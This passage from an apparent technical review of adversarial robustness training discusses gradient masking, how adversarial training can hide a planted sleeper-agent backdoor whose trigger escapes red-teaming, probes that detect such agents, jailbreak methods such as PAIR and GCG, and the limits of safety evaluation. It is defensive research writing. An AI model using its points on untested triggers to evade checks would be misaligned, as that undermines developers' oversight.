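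The outcome resembles gradient masking in that the loss on the training attacks was low, the worst case was as bad as before, and the gap $g$ between them had grown. But the attacking model didn't follow the target's gradients, so misleading gradients can't explain its failure. It failed because its prompts lacked the marker. Adding a random first step to the attack exposes masking in an image classifier trained on one-step attacks, whereas more prompts from the same attacking model would be unlikely to expose the planted behaviour, because they would be unlikely to contain the exact marker. The researchers had also planted the behaviour themselves, while one-step training can produce masking on its own. *Sleeper Agents* therefore shows that adversarial training can hide an existing behaviour, but not that it creates one.

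The comparison with masking works better for searches that follow a score. Shi and colleagues ran three searches against eight other defences for Gemini 2.0. In 8 of the 24 combinations, attacks written for the undefended model worked better than attacks written for the defended one. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defences gave the search a poor signal while leaving the model vulnerable. Attacks transferred from other models exposed masking in image classifiers in the same way. For language models, they are an extra test that takes little compute.

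Later work on hidden behaviours has been more encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues found that latent adversarial training could remove these behaviours even when the trigger was unknown, although Casper and colleagues had seen it strengthen the response to a trigger in some settings. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple classifier applied to the model's activations could predict almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They warned that the classifier's accuracy might be a result of how they had planted the behaviour.

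### Choosing the training attacks

Developers should vary the kind of attack before running longer searches of one kind. In *MIXAT*, including a small share of rewordings in the training data was enough to stop most persuasive rewordings. Fu and colleagues found that training on much longer suffixes gave no extra protection against PAIR. Gemini's calendar results suggest varying the tools and tasks as well.

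Developers also need to update attacks against the current model. Attacks that succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, so most of them would add little to the newer model's training. Ivgi and Berant likewise got much better results when they searched for synonym attacks at every training step than when they searched once against a finished model.

Attacks can be refreshed without running a separate intensive search for every example. Google DeepMind generated thousands of variations from a few successful searches. PATCHER, the method in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, uses each simulated attack for hundreds of updates, though its protection weakens if it keeps the same attack for too long.

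To see whether the training is working, developers should plot attack success against the attacker's computation, and repeat this after every later stage of training. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured four successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. The table gives success rates after ten steps and the computation, in trillions of operations, that the template attack needed to reach 50% risk.

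| Version of the model | PAIR | Template attack | Computation for 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any instruction training | 100% | 100% | 9.2 |
| After training on example answers | 42% | 50% | 52.4 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 75% | 67% | 40.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 79% | 90% | 25.7 |

Of the three trained versions, the one trained only on example answers was the most robust. By the end of training, the template attack needed only half as much computation as it had after the example answers alone. A developer who tested the model early and then kept training would have overestimated the safety of the released version. The curve also shows whether extra training is worth the compute, which matters because Howe and colleagues found that doubling the training compute less than doubles the compute an attacker needs.

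### A stronger attack for validation

At least one attack that is stronger than the training attacks should stay out of training, so that the developer can use it to check the model. On image classifiers this takes little computation. Count one forward and one backward pass together as a pair, and take a training set of 50,000 images:

| | Pairs per epoch | Relative to one-step training |
|---|---|---|
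| One-step training: one attack step and one update per image | 100,000 | 1 |
| One-step training, plus PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images | 110,000 | 1.1 |
| PGD-10 training: ten attack steps and one update per image | 550,000 | 5.5 |

The check adds 10% to each epoch, or an average of 2% if it runs only every five epochs. But Pan found that a collapse can take as few as 75 batches, so with the longer interval a network could train for almost five epochs after a collapse before the developer noticed.

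A sample of 1,000 images is large enough for this purpose. If robust accuracy is about 45%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.45\times0.55/1000}$, or 1.6 percentage points, so the 8-point drop that triggers Pan's reset is five times the standard error. With 100 images the check would add only 1%, but the standard error would be 5 points, and an 8-point drop could easily be noise. Using a weaker attack for the check is also a mistake, since robustness measured with PGD-3 was rising while PGD-10 was breaking the same network.

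A developer who uses PGD-10 to choose a checkpoint needs a different attack to measure that checkpoint's robustness, because the choice favours networks that happen to resist PGD-10. AutoAttack's two PGD versions take up to 1,000 forward-backward pairs per image, so running them once on 1,000 images takes up to a million pairs. A million pairs is as much computation as ten epochs of one-step training, or 10% of a 100-epoch run.

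For language models, it helps to separate the training and test data by attacker as well as by prompt. Cunningham and colleagues compared some of their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data. This guards against a classifier that has only learned the habits of particular attackers. Because the exchanges were a fixed set, new human attackers still had to test the final system.

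### Why language models have no equally reliable check

Researchers trust PGD-10 and AutoAttack as far as they do because the threat model for image classifiers is precise and, in some cases, they can check the attacks against proofs. For a language model, they can't compute the worst case over all the texts someone might send, so they can't measure how many failures the best available attack misses. Human attackers still find some failures that automated attacks miss.

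The stronger attacks also take far more computation than training on an example does. GCG's original setting uses about 256,000 forward passes to find one suffix, while continuous adversarial training uses 20 passes per example. Checking 100 requests with full-length GCG would take about as many passes as training on 1.28 million examples, and it still wouldn't test reworded requests.

Deciding what counts as a failure is also harder for language models than for image classifiers. A classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but a language model's answer needs a judge, and the choice of judge can change a result a great deal, as it did for PATCHER. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, participants often got high scores with very long answers that contained many of the expected terms but were less useful than the scores suggested.

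The form of the test also matters. In Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single requests that might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm. In longer conversations with a simulated user, it responded appropriately throughout in only 58% of cases, or 96% with the instructions that Anthropic's own app adds. The longer test used different grading criteria, which may explain part of the gap, but a developer who ran only the first test would have found almost no failures.

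Finally, the failures that matter most may be too rare for a routine check to find. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, using the usual 95% upper limit of $3/n$ for $n$ attempts. Testing of Anthropic's latest classifiers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries, and a check with 1,000 queries would miss a weakness that rare more than 99% of the time. More queries would help only against the kinds of attack in the test, so even millions of ordinary red-teaming prompts could miss a sleeper agent's trigger.
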